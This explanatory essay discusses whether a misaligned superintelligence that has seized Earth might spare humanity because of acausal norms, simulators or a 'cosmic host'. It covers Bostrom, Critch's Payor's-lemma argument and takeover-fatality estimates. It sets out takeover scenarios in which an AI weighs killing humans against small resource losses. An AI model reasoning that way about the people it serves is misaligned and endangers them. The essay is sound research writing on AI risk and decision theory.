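# Acausal norms and the cosmic host as constraints on a new superintelligence

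## What a new superintelligence might expect from older powers

A few writers in philosophy and AI safety doubt the usual assumption that a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would be the most powerful mind in existence. The universe may hold civilizations far older than ours, or our world may be a computation that somebody else runs. In either case, a new superintelligence would have to consider what those older powers want from it. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that civilizations with no contact could still arrive at common norms by reasoning, which he calls acausal normalcy. If either of them is right, an AI might have a reason for restraint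 that its makers never gave it.

### An AI in control of Earth

Suppose an AI has taken control of Earth and no human can stop it. It is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended and give human welfare no weight or the wrong weight. In this case it wants to make as many paperclips as possible, the field's stock example of an alien goal. It must decide whether to leave humans alive with some resources of their own or use the whole planet to make paperclips.

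A new superintelligence would lose very little by sparing humans. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, self-described low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, estimates that this would delay the AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Delay matters to an AI that means to gather matter and energy from many galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries some of them out of reach. Even so, the loss is probably well under one billionth of everything the AI and others like it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads (running copies of their scanned brains) might bring the loss nearer to a trillionth. Leaving the oceans and the biosphere intact would mean a larger loss than sheltering people, but still less than a billionth on this estimate.

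A superintelligence may refuse to give up even shares as small as these, as Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. An AI that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors could leave a gap so that Earth kept its daylight, and it would lose less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky takes to be $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault doesn't give a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it, since he could spend it on something he wants. Similarly, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would end up with slightly fewer if it left the gap, so it would close the gap unless it got something in return that made up for the loss.

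Optimists and pessimists agree that an AI with full power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill them all, which Redwood Research's notes say would probably happen as a by-product of industry. They disagree about whether an AI would have some small motive to keep humans alive. Redwood's guess is that it probably would, and its notes put the chance of human extinction at around 25 per cent if misaligned AIs take over. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it overwhelmingly more likely that everyone dies, as they argue in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

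Older powers might give the AI that small motive. If sparing humans reduces the AI's prospects by a billionth, then a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward worth a millionth of those prospects exactly offsets the loss. An equal chance that another power would offer the same reward for killing humans would cancel the motive, although it is hard to see why any power would reward killing a powerless species.

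How much such a prospect influences the AI depends on how much extra resources help it achieve its goal. A goal is resource-satiable if a small share of the available resources is enough to achieve it almost fully, and resource-hungry if more resources always help. Human goals are mostly resource-satiable. As Bostrom points out, we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An AI that values every paperclip equally would be indifferent between those two offers. An AI with a resource-satiable goal would lose almost nothing by sparing humans, but it could lose a great deal if an older power punished it for killing them.

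### Contact, simulation and influence without contact

An older power could affect a new superintelligence most directly by meeting it. Probes spreading out from Earth might encounter a civilization that started a billion years earlier, which could trade with the AI, fight it or shut it out depending on how the AI had treated humans. This prospect would influence the AI only if it thought such a meeting was likely enough to prepare for, and that the other civilization could find out what it had done and would care.

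A simulator, meaning a civilization or an AI that runs a computed world containing minds that may not know they are in one, has more control over the new AI. It could switch the AI off or reward it at any time, although Bostrom notes that the purpose of a simulation might require the simulator to leave events alone. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humans build a superintelligence that shares their aims, they should later run many simulations of worlds like ours on the verge of advanced AI. A simulated AI that seizes power but leaves the humans in peace would receive ten planets in the real universe, while one that harms them could expect, at best, a server to run on.

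An AI that has just taken over cannot tell whether its world is real or one of these simulations. By sparing humans, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. If *p* is the probability it assigns to being in a simulation, sparing humans is the better choice when 10*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above one in eleven. This assumes that the AI cares about planets outside the simulation and values each of them equally. An AI that only wants to keep running has even more reason to spare humans, since one extra planet does little for it and a shutdown would take away the only thing it wants.

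In both cases, the AI acts, someone observes the act, and consequences follow by ordinary cause and effect. But the simulation case is causal in this way only from the AI's side. The civilization that hands out the ten planets hopes to protect humans in another world where alignment failed, which it cannot physically reach. Matolcsi therefore regards his scheme as basically a form of acausal trade, and Redwood Research's notes describe simulation as a way to make such trades with AIs whose decision theory is naive.

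Acausal influence in the strict sense is a dependence between the choices of agents who cannot affect each other physically, which arises because they reason alike or predict each other. Bostrom describes how an older power could use it. If an AI cares about what happens in the region the power controls, the power can base its actions there on its model of how the AI behaves. For example, a civilization too far away to exchange signals with Earth might predict whether new superintelligences spare their makers, and make paperclips in its own galaxies if they do. An AI gains from this arrangement only if it wants paperclips everywhere, not just within its own reach, and counts its own choice as bearing on what the civilization predicted. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent should reason this way.

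### One dilemma and three decision theories

Two AIs of almost identical design are on planets too far apart for any message to arrive in time. Each controls one unit of resources. It can keep the unit and gain 1, or spend it on the other AI's goal, in which case the other AI gains 3 because the spender's surroundings are better suited to that goal. The table shows the payoff to one of the AIs.

| | The other gives | The other keeps |
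|---|---|---|
| **This AI gives** | 3 | 0 |
| **This AI keeps** | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by keeping, whatever the other does, but both do better if both give than if both keep. Suppose also that the two designs are known to choose alike 90 per cent of the time.

A causal decision theorist asks which act would cause the best outcome. Nothing this AI does can affect the other, so the probability *q* that the other gives is the same whichever act it considers. Giving yields 3*q*. Keeping yields 4*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 3*q* + 1. Keeping is better by 1, the value of the unit itself, for every *q*. In the diagrams of *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023), this reasoning amounts to cutting every link that leads into the decision, so it leaves out the shared design that makes the two AIs agree.

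An evidential decision theorist chooses the act that would be the best news to learn they had performed. If this AI gives, that is evidence that its near-copy gives too, so giving is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. Keeping is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so the AI gives. With a match rate of *m* instead of 90 per cent, giving is worth 3*m* and keeping 4 − 3*m*, so giving is better only when *m* is above two thirds. The need to estimate *m* is a real weakness outside the laboratory. Test records could provide an estimate for two AIs from the same developer, but an AI reasoning about an unknown, distant civilization has no such records.

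Updateless decision theory goes further by having an agent choose a whole policy, as if it had not yet learned the particulars of its situation, and then stick to it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory with this feature, in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure, rather than which physical act, causes the best outcome. If the 90 per cent agreement comes from shared reasoning, choosing the output of that reasoning largely settles what both AIs do, so the updateless AI also gives.

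The evidential and the updateless AI choose differently when one player can observe the other's move. Suppose the two players are exact copies, close enough to see each other, and a coin toss decides who moves first while the other watches. If they are evidential AIs, a second mover that has just seen the other give learns nothing more about that move from its own choice. Keeping now yields 4 and giving yields 3, so it keeps. The first mover foresees this and keeps too, and both end with 1. An updateless AI compares policies from before the toss. If both copies follow "give first, and return a gift", each gets 3 in either position. If both follow "give first, but keep after receiving a gift", each gets 0 or 4 depending on the coin, an average of 2. The updateless AI therefore adopts the first policy, and gives even after it has received the other's gift. *Characterising Decision Theories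 with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) provides graphs that can formally define this updatelessness.

The AI in control of Earth seems much like the second mover, because it already has what the bargain would require it to give up. Bostrom raises the related worry that some self-interested reasons for respecting norms may hold only while an agent is uncertain about its position, and that a better-informed agent may no longer have that uncertainty.

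Philosophers have not settled which decision theory is right. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, report that many decision theorists think it rational to defect (here, to keep) even against a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, and would cooperate even with an opponent that matched them only 90 per cent of the time. It is also unknown which theory a misaligned AI would follow. If it were a strict causal reasoner, distant civilizations would no longer influence its choices, but the possibility of meeting aliens or being inside a simulation would matter to it just as much as before.

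### Reasons, and what they are reasons to obey

If a new superintelligence comes to believe in older powers with views about its conduct, Bostrom distinguishes two sorts of reason it could have to respect them. A prudential reason rests on the agent's own goals. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would comply because doing so leads to more paperclips. A moral reason does not depend on what the agent stands to gain. In one of his examples, a passenger in a train's sleeping compartment is strong enough to shut the window, but everyone else has asked to keep it open. The passenger may still have a moral reason to leave it open. Bostrom expects superintelligences to recognise both sorts of reason, but only prudential reasons can be relied on to influence every superintelligence. Moral reasons may influence only an AI that already has moral motives. The paperclip maximizer may well have none,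 so its treatment of the humans in its power would depend almost entirely on prudential reasons.

It also matters what the AI would be complying with. A command comes from one particular power that can reward or punish. Matolcsi's simulators in effect issue a command, and an AI that obeys it has to guess what they want but doesn't need to consider whether any other AI obeys. In a trade, two particular parties each do what the other wants because they expect the other to do the same. A trade would save humans only if some partner valued human survival, had paperclips to offer and could predict this AI.

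A norm is a general rule that many agents keep because each expects the others to keep it, as when drivers stay on one side of the road. No single power has to issue it, and agents can follow it without getting something in return each time. An acausal norm is one that agents out of contact each adopt because they expect the others to reach it by the same reasoning. Critch thinks such norms matter more than one-to-one trades. The difference could be large for humans, because a rule against destroying the weaker species that built you would cover us even if nobody elsewhere knew we existed. But a norm that powerful agents worked out for dealing with each other might not cover us.

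Whether any of this helps the humans in the running case depends on four questions. The first is whether older powers exist, although the AI acts on what it believes, so its mistaken belief in them could save people or its mistaken disbelief kill them. The second is whether those powers share norms, and whether a new AI could work them out before it had met anyone who keeps them. The third is whether the norms protect a species that has lost control of its planet and has little to offer in return. The fourth is whether a misaligned AI would comply, given its goal, its decision theory and the possibility that it will one day conclude that nobody is watching.

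## Bostrom's case that a new superintelligence should defer to older ones

Bostrom argues that older powers probably exist, that they may have norms, and that anyone who builds a superintelligence therefore has reason to make it respect those norms. Most of his argument concerns what humans should create rather than what a misaligned AI would do. The 2024 paper is a draft (version 0.5) written as nested bullet points, and it gives no figures for how likely its main claims are.

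### The steps of the argument

1. Human civilization is probably not alone: a cosmic host exists.
2. The host may not directly control every region of the cosmos.
3. It may care about what happens in regions it does not control.
4. It may be able to influence those regions indirectly.
5. Its members may share norms.
6. If they do, we have both prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms.
7. We therefore have reason to make any superintelligence we build a "good cosmic citizen", which respects the host's norms as its own power grows.

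Step 1 rests mainly on the chance that our world is a simulation and on the size of the universe, which may be one of many. Bostrom also counts divine beings and superintelligences that humans will create as possible hosts. Including our own future creations makes it more likely that a host exists at some time, but it doesn't strengthen the case for deference, because if the only host is one that our own AI will found, that AI has nobody older to defer to.

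A host might leave a region alone because it can't get there or because it would rather not interfere. In one of Bostrom's examples, parents want their child to take over the family farm, and a legal serum would guarantee that the child chooses to. The parents might refuse to use the serum out of respect for the child's autonomy and still hope the child chooses the farm. If a host could be like these parents, an AI that sees no sign of interference on Earth can't conclude that no host cares what it does.

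The host might care about such a region out of benevolence. Its reasons might also be strategic, because one member may want an AI to behave in a certain way if a second member is predicting that behaviour and will treat the first member according to the prediction. A region that is out of reach today may also come within reach later, since the AI could meet another civilization, join the host itself, or outlast whatever constraint kept a simulator from intervening. Bostrom compares this to religious views on which God decides a soul's fate only after it has had the chance to choose freely on Earth.

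Only step 1 includes the word "probably". Suppose, for illustration, that step 1 is 90 per cent likely, and that steps 3, 4 and 5 each have an even chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The probability that all four hold is then about 11 per cent. That is plenty to justify a precaution that requires almost no sacrifice. Justifying a precaution that requires a large sacrifice would take some estimate of how much the host could give or take away, which Bostrom doesn't offer.

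### Self-interest and three moral grounds

An agent has prudential reasons to comply because the host could help or harm what the agent cares about. Bostrom offers three alternative grounds for the moral reasons, which suit different theories of what morality is.

On the view Bostrom calls constitutive, cosmic norms, or idealized versions of them, are part of what morality consists of, so breaking them is itself wrong, at least by the standards of what he calls "higher morality".

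The derivative ground assumes that morality has some other source but still tells us to respect other people's rules. Examples include the passenger who leaves the train window open, a guest who follows house rules even when they seem odd and misguided, and a new immigrant who obeys the law. The immigrant had no part in making the laws and thinks some of them mildly harmful, and nobody would detect a violation, but Bostrom thinks there may still be a moral reason to obey. The immigrant is the closest of these to a new AI, which would also arrive after others had written the rules, possibly with nobody watching.

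These examples support only limited deference. Unlike the guest and the immigrant, who chose to come, an AI doesn't choose its universe. It also has to guess what the host wants, whereas the other passengers asked for the window to stay open. Most importantly for humans, the laws in the example are only mildly harmful. Few people think an immigrant should obey a law that requires killing someone, so the derivative ground wouldn't give an AI much reason to follow a cosmic norm that required it to sacrifice its makers.

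The epistemic ground suits people who think moral truth is independent of what anyone wants or agrees to. The members of a cosmic host would vastly surpass us in almost every other field of knowledge, and Bostrom asks why our species, with its idiosyncratic evolution and troubled history, would be better than them at finding moral truths. The obvious difficulty is that, without a message from the host, our only evidence about its moral opinions is our own moral thinking. Bostrom replies that it can still help to imagine how a disinterested observer, or a creature with a different evolutionary origin, would judge a dispute. We could also keep resources in reserve until we learn more, and stay willing to use them for moral ends.

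On the constitutive ground, moral truth depends on norms, while on the epistemic ground it is independent of them. Relying on both views helps the argument, because each gives a person who is unsure which is right some reason to defer. But neither supports deference for someone who thinks morality expresses specifically human attitudes. That person has only the derivative ground, with its limits.

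### Morality in layers

The constitutive ground comes from an earlier draft, *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom 2022), which builds an account of morality up from anger and blame. People learn to predict which acts will make others angry. Groups settle on norms, with powerful and prestigious members having more say, and punish those who break them. A society's moral norms are the rules that would describe its patterns of praise and blame if those patterns were slightly idealized. For example, if people condemn an act only because they have their facts wrong, no moral norm forbids it. The idealization has to be slight because an accused person can point out a factual mistake but can't wait for the accusers to reflect for a million years.

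Communities are nested, and so are their norms. A profession, for example, has its own ethics within the broader norms of a civilization. Bostrom conjectures that the cosmic host established the outermost norms. These could be far more idealized than human ones, because a superintelligence can work out what long reflection would conclude, and an old civilization may have had time to reach those conclusions and act on them.

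An agent could have reason to attend to the outermost layer even if only its immediate neighbours can affect it. Bostrom gives the example of an office worker whom only the junior manager can affect. The worker has to please the junior manager, but should also keep track of what the senior manager wants, since that helps determine how the junior manager will react. Similarly, a new AI that expects to meet one nearby civilization might ask whom that civilization answers to. Where local and higher norms conflict, Bostrom suggests we may need to act like skilled diplomats, because local norms affect us immediately and we can't ignore them.

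Bostrom considers the worry that the weak have no protection under an account that gives the powerful more say over norms and then defines morality by those norms. He replies that norms protecting the weak can arise from power struggles, as when one elite faction makes a deal with the wider population to defeat another. Altruistic individuals can also use their influence to shape the norms, or use their own resources to help where no norm requires it. Higher morality might also require some care for the weak. The definition of morality doesn't guarantee any of these protections, so whether cosmic norms protect humans depends on which norms the host has.

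Bostrom also replies that words such as "wrong" may refer to one particular standard regardless of what other societies think, much as a proper name refers to one person. People in a society whose norm was "might makes right" could then truly say, in their own language, that they may treat the powerless as they like. But their word for "may" would mean something different from ours, and mistreating the powerless would still be wrong in our sense.

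This reply is a problem for the constitutive ground. If our word "wrong" refers to human standards, a cosmic norm that permitted an AI to kill humans wouldn't make the killing permissible in our sense. The constitutive ground works only if our moral words refer to the norms of the highest layer. This idea has some support, since people do sometimes reject a local rule by appealing to a higher one. But Bostrom notes that such appeals fail in practice when it takes a lot of idealization to see their force, and appeals to a cosmic host's norms could require that much.

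Bostrom guesses that, under the host's norms, we should avoid harming or disrespecting local instances of things the host probably cares about, cooperate where everyone can gain, secure resources that cosmic norms will later govern, and be modest about getting our own way. He thinks these norms might even be summarized as "loving kindness". A considerate human would recommend much the same, which makes the guesses easy to accept but also suggests they may reflect human morality more than any evidence about a host.

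Bostrom writes that one good reason to save a bumblebee that strays into the house is "to play C with the great unknown", where C means cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. He doesn't think this requires putting a value on the bee, multiplying it by the number of insects one could save, and devoting one's life to saving them. He thinks cosmic cooperation is worth some effort even if it has only a small chance of working. One of his open questions is how the approach should handle Pascal's mugging, the problem that a tiny chance of a vast reward can seem to justify any sacrifice. Until someone solves that problem, the reasoning is safest for acts that require little sacrifice, such as saving the bee or, for an AI, sparing the species that built it.

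### What a good cosmic citizen does and what it may keep

Bostrom compares building a superintelligence to raising a child. Parents have moral and prudential reasons to raise children who respect their community's norms, and he thinks the builders of a superintelligence have similar reasons. A good cosmic citizen cooperates broadly, contributes to the welfare of others and doesn't push its own preferences too hard. If members of the host are in conflict, a good citizen may help end the conflict, as third parties do in human wars when they deliver aid or propose settlements. He warns that clumsy meddling could worsen the conflict and draw the newcomer into it.

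Cosmic norms may allow a good citizen to use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes, however idiosyncratic. A paperclip maximizer that complied with the norms might keep some of its galaxies for paperclips, and an AI that cared about humans could use its share to help us. Bostrom suggests in the 2022 draft that we may want the AI to "cherish its parents and look after us in our old age", and adds that a little might go a long way. Sparing humans would take so few resources on a cosmic scale that even a very small share would be enough.

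A citizen may also have some say in the norms, but it doesn't get to decide how much. Bostrom lists several ways influence might be divided across the cosmos, including one vote per person, per civilization or per joule of free energy, and extra votes for older or more powerful civilizations. Earth would have as much influence as a civilization that filled a galaxy if each civilization had one vote, and almost none if votes were allotted by energy. Two civilizations that each adopted the scheme most favourable to itself could both claim most of the votes, and would be back to settling the matter by force. He concludes that we ought not to pick the scheme that seems fairest to us and insist on it "come what may".

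Bostrom leaves open how anyone established the right scheme, and a new AI would have to work it out from a distance. Humanity might also start with little influence. It could gain some through its own strength, under a cosmic welfare norm, or as a gift from a generous member of the host, as Bostrom suggests in the 2022 draft. Arguments and information would presumably count even if they came from someone with no influence, since a good reason is useful to everyone whoever gives it.

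Good citizenship may also depend on motive. Bostrom thinks that approaching the host with a hard maximizing mindset might itself be wrong, and that the host may scrutinize how a newcomer reached its decision as well as the decision. He writes that "game theory may be morally suspect". An AI that spared humans only because it calculated that the host would probably reward it might then fall short of full citizenship. If the host rewards only sincere goodwill, such an AI also has less prudential reason to spare them.

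### Whether the host wants superintelligence, and how soon

Bostrom then argues that the host may want us to build superintelligence. Cosmic norms have little effect here at present because humans mostly don't know what the norms require, aren't motivated to follow them, and have almost no power beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence would be better at working out the norms and the reasons for obeying them, and far better at acting on them across a large region, so the host's influence over our region would probably grow.

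Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence fully aligned with the host would be desirable under a wide range of host values, because it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would rather it didn't exist. One that was merely decent and cooperative could still be a useful trading partner, but an antagonistic one might be worse for the host than none at all.

The host might care when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom thinks the passage of time itself is relatively unimportant, since a century is negligible on an astronomical scale. A host that cared about people alive today might disagree, because around 60 million of them die every year. If it cared about digital minds, a delay could add to what it values. Their number may be doubling about once a year, so a one-year pause shortly before superintelligence could more than double the total time they had lived by then. A simulator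 might also care about the resources needed to run the simulation, which could rise or fall with delay, depending on whether the simulation stops at a fixed date or when superintelligence appears.

Bostrom gives more weight to the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. A delay leaves more time for a catastrophe, or for a regime to use AI to suppress dissent and freeze civilization permanently. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer a year ahead of its rivals voluntarily stops to check its safety mechanisms. In the other, opponents of AI persuade world leaders to ban everyone from running advanced models. He expects the voluntary pause to end by itself as rivals catch up. During the ban, attitudes might harden and the enforcing agencies might grow stronger, so the ban is more likely to become permanent.

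Bostrom says it is very unclear whether delay would improve or worsen the AI's character. Waiting gives researchers more time to solve alignment, but an early start might leave the AI less spare computing power to expand into, which could make its rise less explosive and easier to control. He is also unsure whether an AI aligned with humans would suit the host better than a misaligned one. He tentatively concludes that, other things being equal, the host disfavours delays that significantly raise the risk of never building superintelligence. If a delay doesn't raise that risk much, the host may prefer that we solve alignment first, provided the resulting AI is friendly enough to the host.

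A simple model shows why the condition "other things being equal" matters a great deal here. Let *b* be the chance that someone eventually builds superintelligence and *c* the chance that it turns out cooperative. Compared with no superintelligence, a cooperative one benefits the host by *G* and an antagonistic one harms it by *H*. The expected value to the host is then *b* × [*cG* − (1 − *c*)*H*].

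Suppose *G* is 1, *H* is 0.5, *b* is 95 per cent and *c* is 60 per cent, which gives a value of 0.38. A delay that only lowers *b* to 90 per cent reduces the value to 0.36, so the host disfavours it. But if the delay also raises *c* to about 61.5 per cent, the value returns to 0.38, and any larger increase in *c* makes the host favour waiting. With these payoffs, if *c* is below one third, the host would prefer that nobody built the superintelligence. The voluntary shutdown that reassured Bostrom wouldn't help in that case, because only a host-aligned AI would shut itself down.

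The argument also assumes that the host would lose our region unless a superintelligence were built on Earth. This assumption doesn't fit a simulator, which, as Bostrom acknowledges, could choose whether and when superintelligence appears in our world unless some constraint prevented it. Distant civilizations fit better, but the host might lose very little from a failure on Earth if one of them would eventually settle our part of the universe anyway. The argument is therefore strongest if the host consists of civilizations that care about our region but can never reach it, and these civilizations would also have the least power over a new AI.

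Bostrom's view of good citizenship also weighs against haste. He says that cosmic norms might apply to how we reach superintelligence and the attitudes we bring to it. If so, a reckless race could offend the host even if it produced a cooperative AI. The host's preference, if we knew it, would be only one consideration alongside the danger to people now alive. Bostrom says he isn't attempting an overall assessment.

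Bostrom's fuller analysis of timing, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), leaves out the cosmic host, so its results don't depend on whether one exists. He sets aside aliens, simulation, theology and trade between superintelligences as "arcane" considerations. He calls them relevant and important but hard to analyse, and cites the 2024 draft in a footnote. His simplest model compares an average of 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence with about 1,400 years if superintelligence goes well and ends ageing. On those figures, launching immediately gives a higher life expectancy than never launching, provided the risk of killing everyone is below 97 per cent. With more realistic assumptions, many versions of the model favour moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

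### Religious and political responses

Some readers thought the 2024 draft showed that Bostrom had changed his mind about speed. In Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* (2024), an organizer of a colloquium that discussed the draft interprets him as warming to the idea of building superintelligence fast, but admits that his many caveats make it hard to know what he really thinks. The draft partly supports this reading, since one of its headings states that the host might favour a short timeline. But it doesn't support haste for its own sake, because the concern behind that heading is the risk of superintelligence never being built.

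The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2024), in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, holds that the cosmic host is God in function, if not in name. He substitutes "God" for "cosmic host" in Bostrom's conclusions and finds that they closely match his own beliefs. In Mormon teaching, God gave up power over the world so that people could exercise agency and learn to become like God, which resembles a host that cares about a region but refrains from controlling it. On timing, Cannon understands Bostrom to mean that God may care less about speed than about the probability of a good outcome. He compares this to a Book of Mormon passage about running a race diligently but no faster than one has strength.

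The religious reading adds a reason, missing from the paper, to expect the host to be good. Bostrom defines the host by whose preferences dominate, so quarrelsome or indifferent powers would qualify. Cannon argues that intelligences of roughly equal power tend to cooperate, and that cooperation among superintelligences would in the limit look just like compassion. He concludes that superintelligences with peers are probably more compassionate than we are. But the tendency he describes holds between equals, and humans would be nowhere near equal to a superintelligence. His argument still needs to show that compassion among the powerful extends to those who can offer them nothing.

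A political objection is that talk of a cosmic host hides choices that people ought to make openly. People have opposed interests in whether to build superintelligence, who should control it and how much of the future should belong to humans. Someone who says that a higher power wants superintelligence built can present one side's preference as a duty, and the people who would bear the risk have no way to question that higher power. For example, whether a leading company or the world's governments should decide when to stop is a dispute about authority and accountability, but when Bostrom compares the two pauses, he treats it as a question of which is more likely to end.

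In his defence, Bostrom doesn't claim that the host's wishes settle policy, and a real host would matter whether or not it was politically convenient to mention it. The objection applies to anyone who claims to speak for a host, for as long as nobody can check what the host wants, but it doesn't show that there is no host.

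## Critch's case for norms reached by reasoning alone

Bostrom's argument depends on shared norms among civilizations that have never met, but he says little about how those norms would arise. In a March 2023 essay on acausal normalcy, Andrew Critch argues that such civilizations could reason their way to the same general rules, and that these rules would resemble ordinary human norms such as honesty, nonviolence and mercy.

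Critch also wanted to calm people down. A few people had told him that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He blames how others had presented the topic, especially stories about one distant or future power that treats us very badly. He thinks dwelling on the worst possible bargain is a poor way to find good ones.

### From trades to norms

Critch accepts that civilizations out of contact may have something to offer each other, but he thinks the usual story about acausal trade, which relies on simulation, gets the method, the partner and the product wrong. In that story, civilization A cares about animal welfare and civilization B likes beautiful paperclips. A simulates B to find out what B will do, but B's choice depends on A's, so the simulated B is simulating A, and that A is simulating another B. If this works, A makes some paperclips and B gives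 some animals happy lives.

Critch would replace the simulations with arguments. We can know that two odd numbers always add up to an even one without checking every pair, and A may be able to know how B treats civilizations like A without simulating B step by step. Nested simulations continue forever unless something stops them, whereas two parties can write finite proofs about each other.

That saving depends on A being able to prove things about B. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network. Two programs can also simulate each other without running forever. In a design by Caspar Oesterheld, a program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated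 opponent does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one cooperates outright, and every program above it then cooperates too. If the probability is 5 per cent, the chain is 20 programs long on average. Simulations can also influence causal decision theorists. So Critch may be right that argument usually takes less computation than simulation, but some civilizations would probably still run simulations.

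Critch thinks serving B alone is inefficient when many other civilizations could reward the same act. If one civilization in a million values paperclips and one in ten values being asked for consent, respecting consent pleases 100,000 times as many civilizations. Choosing a single partner is also nearly impossible without contact. In the discussion of *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026), one commenter points out that there are far more possible partners than atoms in the visible universe, too many for even a superintelligence to model one by one. Another suspects that every proposed partner has rivals who want something different, a problem Pascal's wager also faces because other gods might reward belief in them.

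Predicting a whole population takes less information than predicting one of its members. Someone may be sure there will be a traffic jam tomorrow without being able to name any driver in it. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal to act on the values of distant agents who reason as you do, also relies on estimates about whole populations.

Finally, civilizations could agree on rules as well as goods. They might agree not to harm third parties, and Critch says such an agreement is as simple to write down as a trade. They might also refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do with embargoes. For example, a civilization could refuse every bargain that rests on a threat, expecting others that reason alike to refuse as well. Each civilization therefore has some kind of vote on what the rest value or tolerate. Critch doesn't say how much a vote counts for, so the dispute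 Bostrom describes, over whether to count civilizations or joules, arises here too.

### Payor's lemma

A norm of this kind looks circular, since every civilization is waiting for assurance that the others will keep it. Critch answers with a short result in logic by James Payor. It concerns what a formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, can prove. Read □ as "it is provable that" and the arrow as "if ... then". Payor's lemma is:

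**If □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable.**

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch lets x stand for "everyone in the group cooperates". The inner part of the lemma, □x → x, then means that if the group's cooperation is provable, the group does cooperate, which is a narrow kind of trustworthiness. This can fail because a formal verifier can have bugs and a group of people can misunderstand itself. The lemma's premise is that the group will cooperate if it can prove that it is trustworthy in this sense. The proof takes six lines, each of which is provable.

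| | Formula | In words | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. | If x is true, "if anything, then x" is true as well. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy. | Adding line 1 to a proof of x gives a proof of □x → x. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | If the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates. | This is the premise. |
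| 4 | □x → x | The group is trustworthy. | Line 2 leads from □x to the condition in line 3, which leads to x. |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | The group is provably trustworthy. | Lines 1 to 4 are a proof of it. |
| 6 | x | The group cooperates. | Line 5 meets the condition in line 3. |

Nobody has to go first, because the premise is only that the group will act in a certain way if a condition is met, and the proof shows that having this policy is enough to meet it.

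Earlier work on cooperation between programs used Löb's theorem, which says that if □x → x is provable, so is x. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch estimates that Payor's approach takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem.

### Two AIs with a border between them

Suppose two AIs, A and B, control adjoining regions. Let *a* mean that A stays out of B's region unless B consents, let *b* mean that B does the same for A, and let *x* mean that both are true. Each AI's policy is to respect the other's border if it can prove □*x* → *x*.

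A's policy is □(□x → x) → *a*, and B's is □(□x → x) → *b*. The two policies share a condition, so together they give □(□x → x) → x, which is line 3 of the proof. If each AI can verify that both policies are in force, the other lines follow, and both AIs stay on their own side. Critch extends the result to larger groups whose members use different proof systems, as long as every system includes ordinary arithmetic and a statement counts as proved only when every member can prove it.

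The policy would be dangerous if an invader could exploit it. Suppose B always invades and A can prove this. Then x is false, and □x → x holds only if x has no proof. To prove □x → x, A would therefore have to prove that x has no proof, which amounts to proving that its own system is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this sort can prove its own consistency. A therefore never meets its condition for restraint, and if it has no other reason for restraint, it remains free to defend itself.

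A reader of Critch's post had a related worry. A statement of the form "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so an agent that proved there was no argument for cooperating would have to cooperate. The reader called this a self-destructive property and asked why any agent would give it to itself. Payor replied that the case never arises, because a consistent system can't prove that a statement has no proof of any length. An agent with limited time could still prove that a statement has no *short* proof, and the discussion contains only sketches of the lemma for such agents.

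### What the lemma leaves open

The two AIs could complete the proof because each could inspect the other's policy. An AI on Earth can't inspect the policy of an unknown civilization in another galaxy, so it would have to infer the policy from general facts about how civilizations develop. It could estimate how probable a policy is this way, but it couldn't prove that the civilization follows it.

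The lemma can be adapted to probabilities. Abram Demski argues in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is very fragile, because small differences in what the parties can prove may determine whether they cooperate. Löb's theorem also fails for ordinary confidence. A person can be confident that their opinion about x is accurate without being confident that x is true, because they may think x is very unlikely.

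Payor's lemma does better. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* gives a version in which □x means that the probability of x is above a fixed threshold. Line 2 still holds because □x → x follows from x, so it is at least as likely as x and passes any threshold that x passes. This version is more realistic, but the agents must still know that they all have the policy in line 3, and a civilization that has never met the others has no direct way to learn this.

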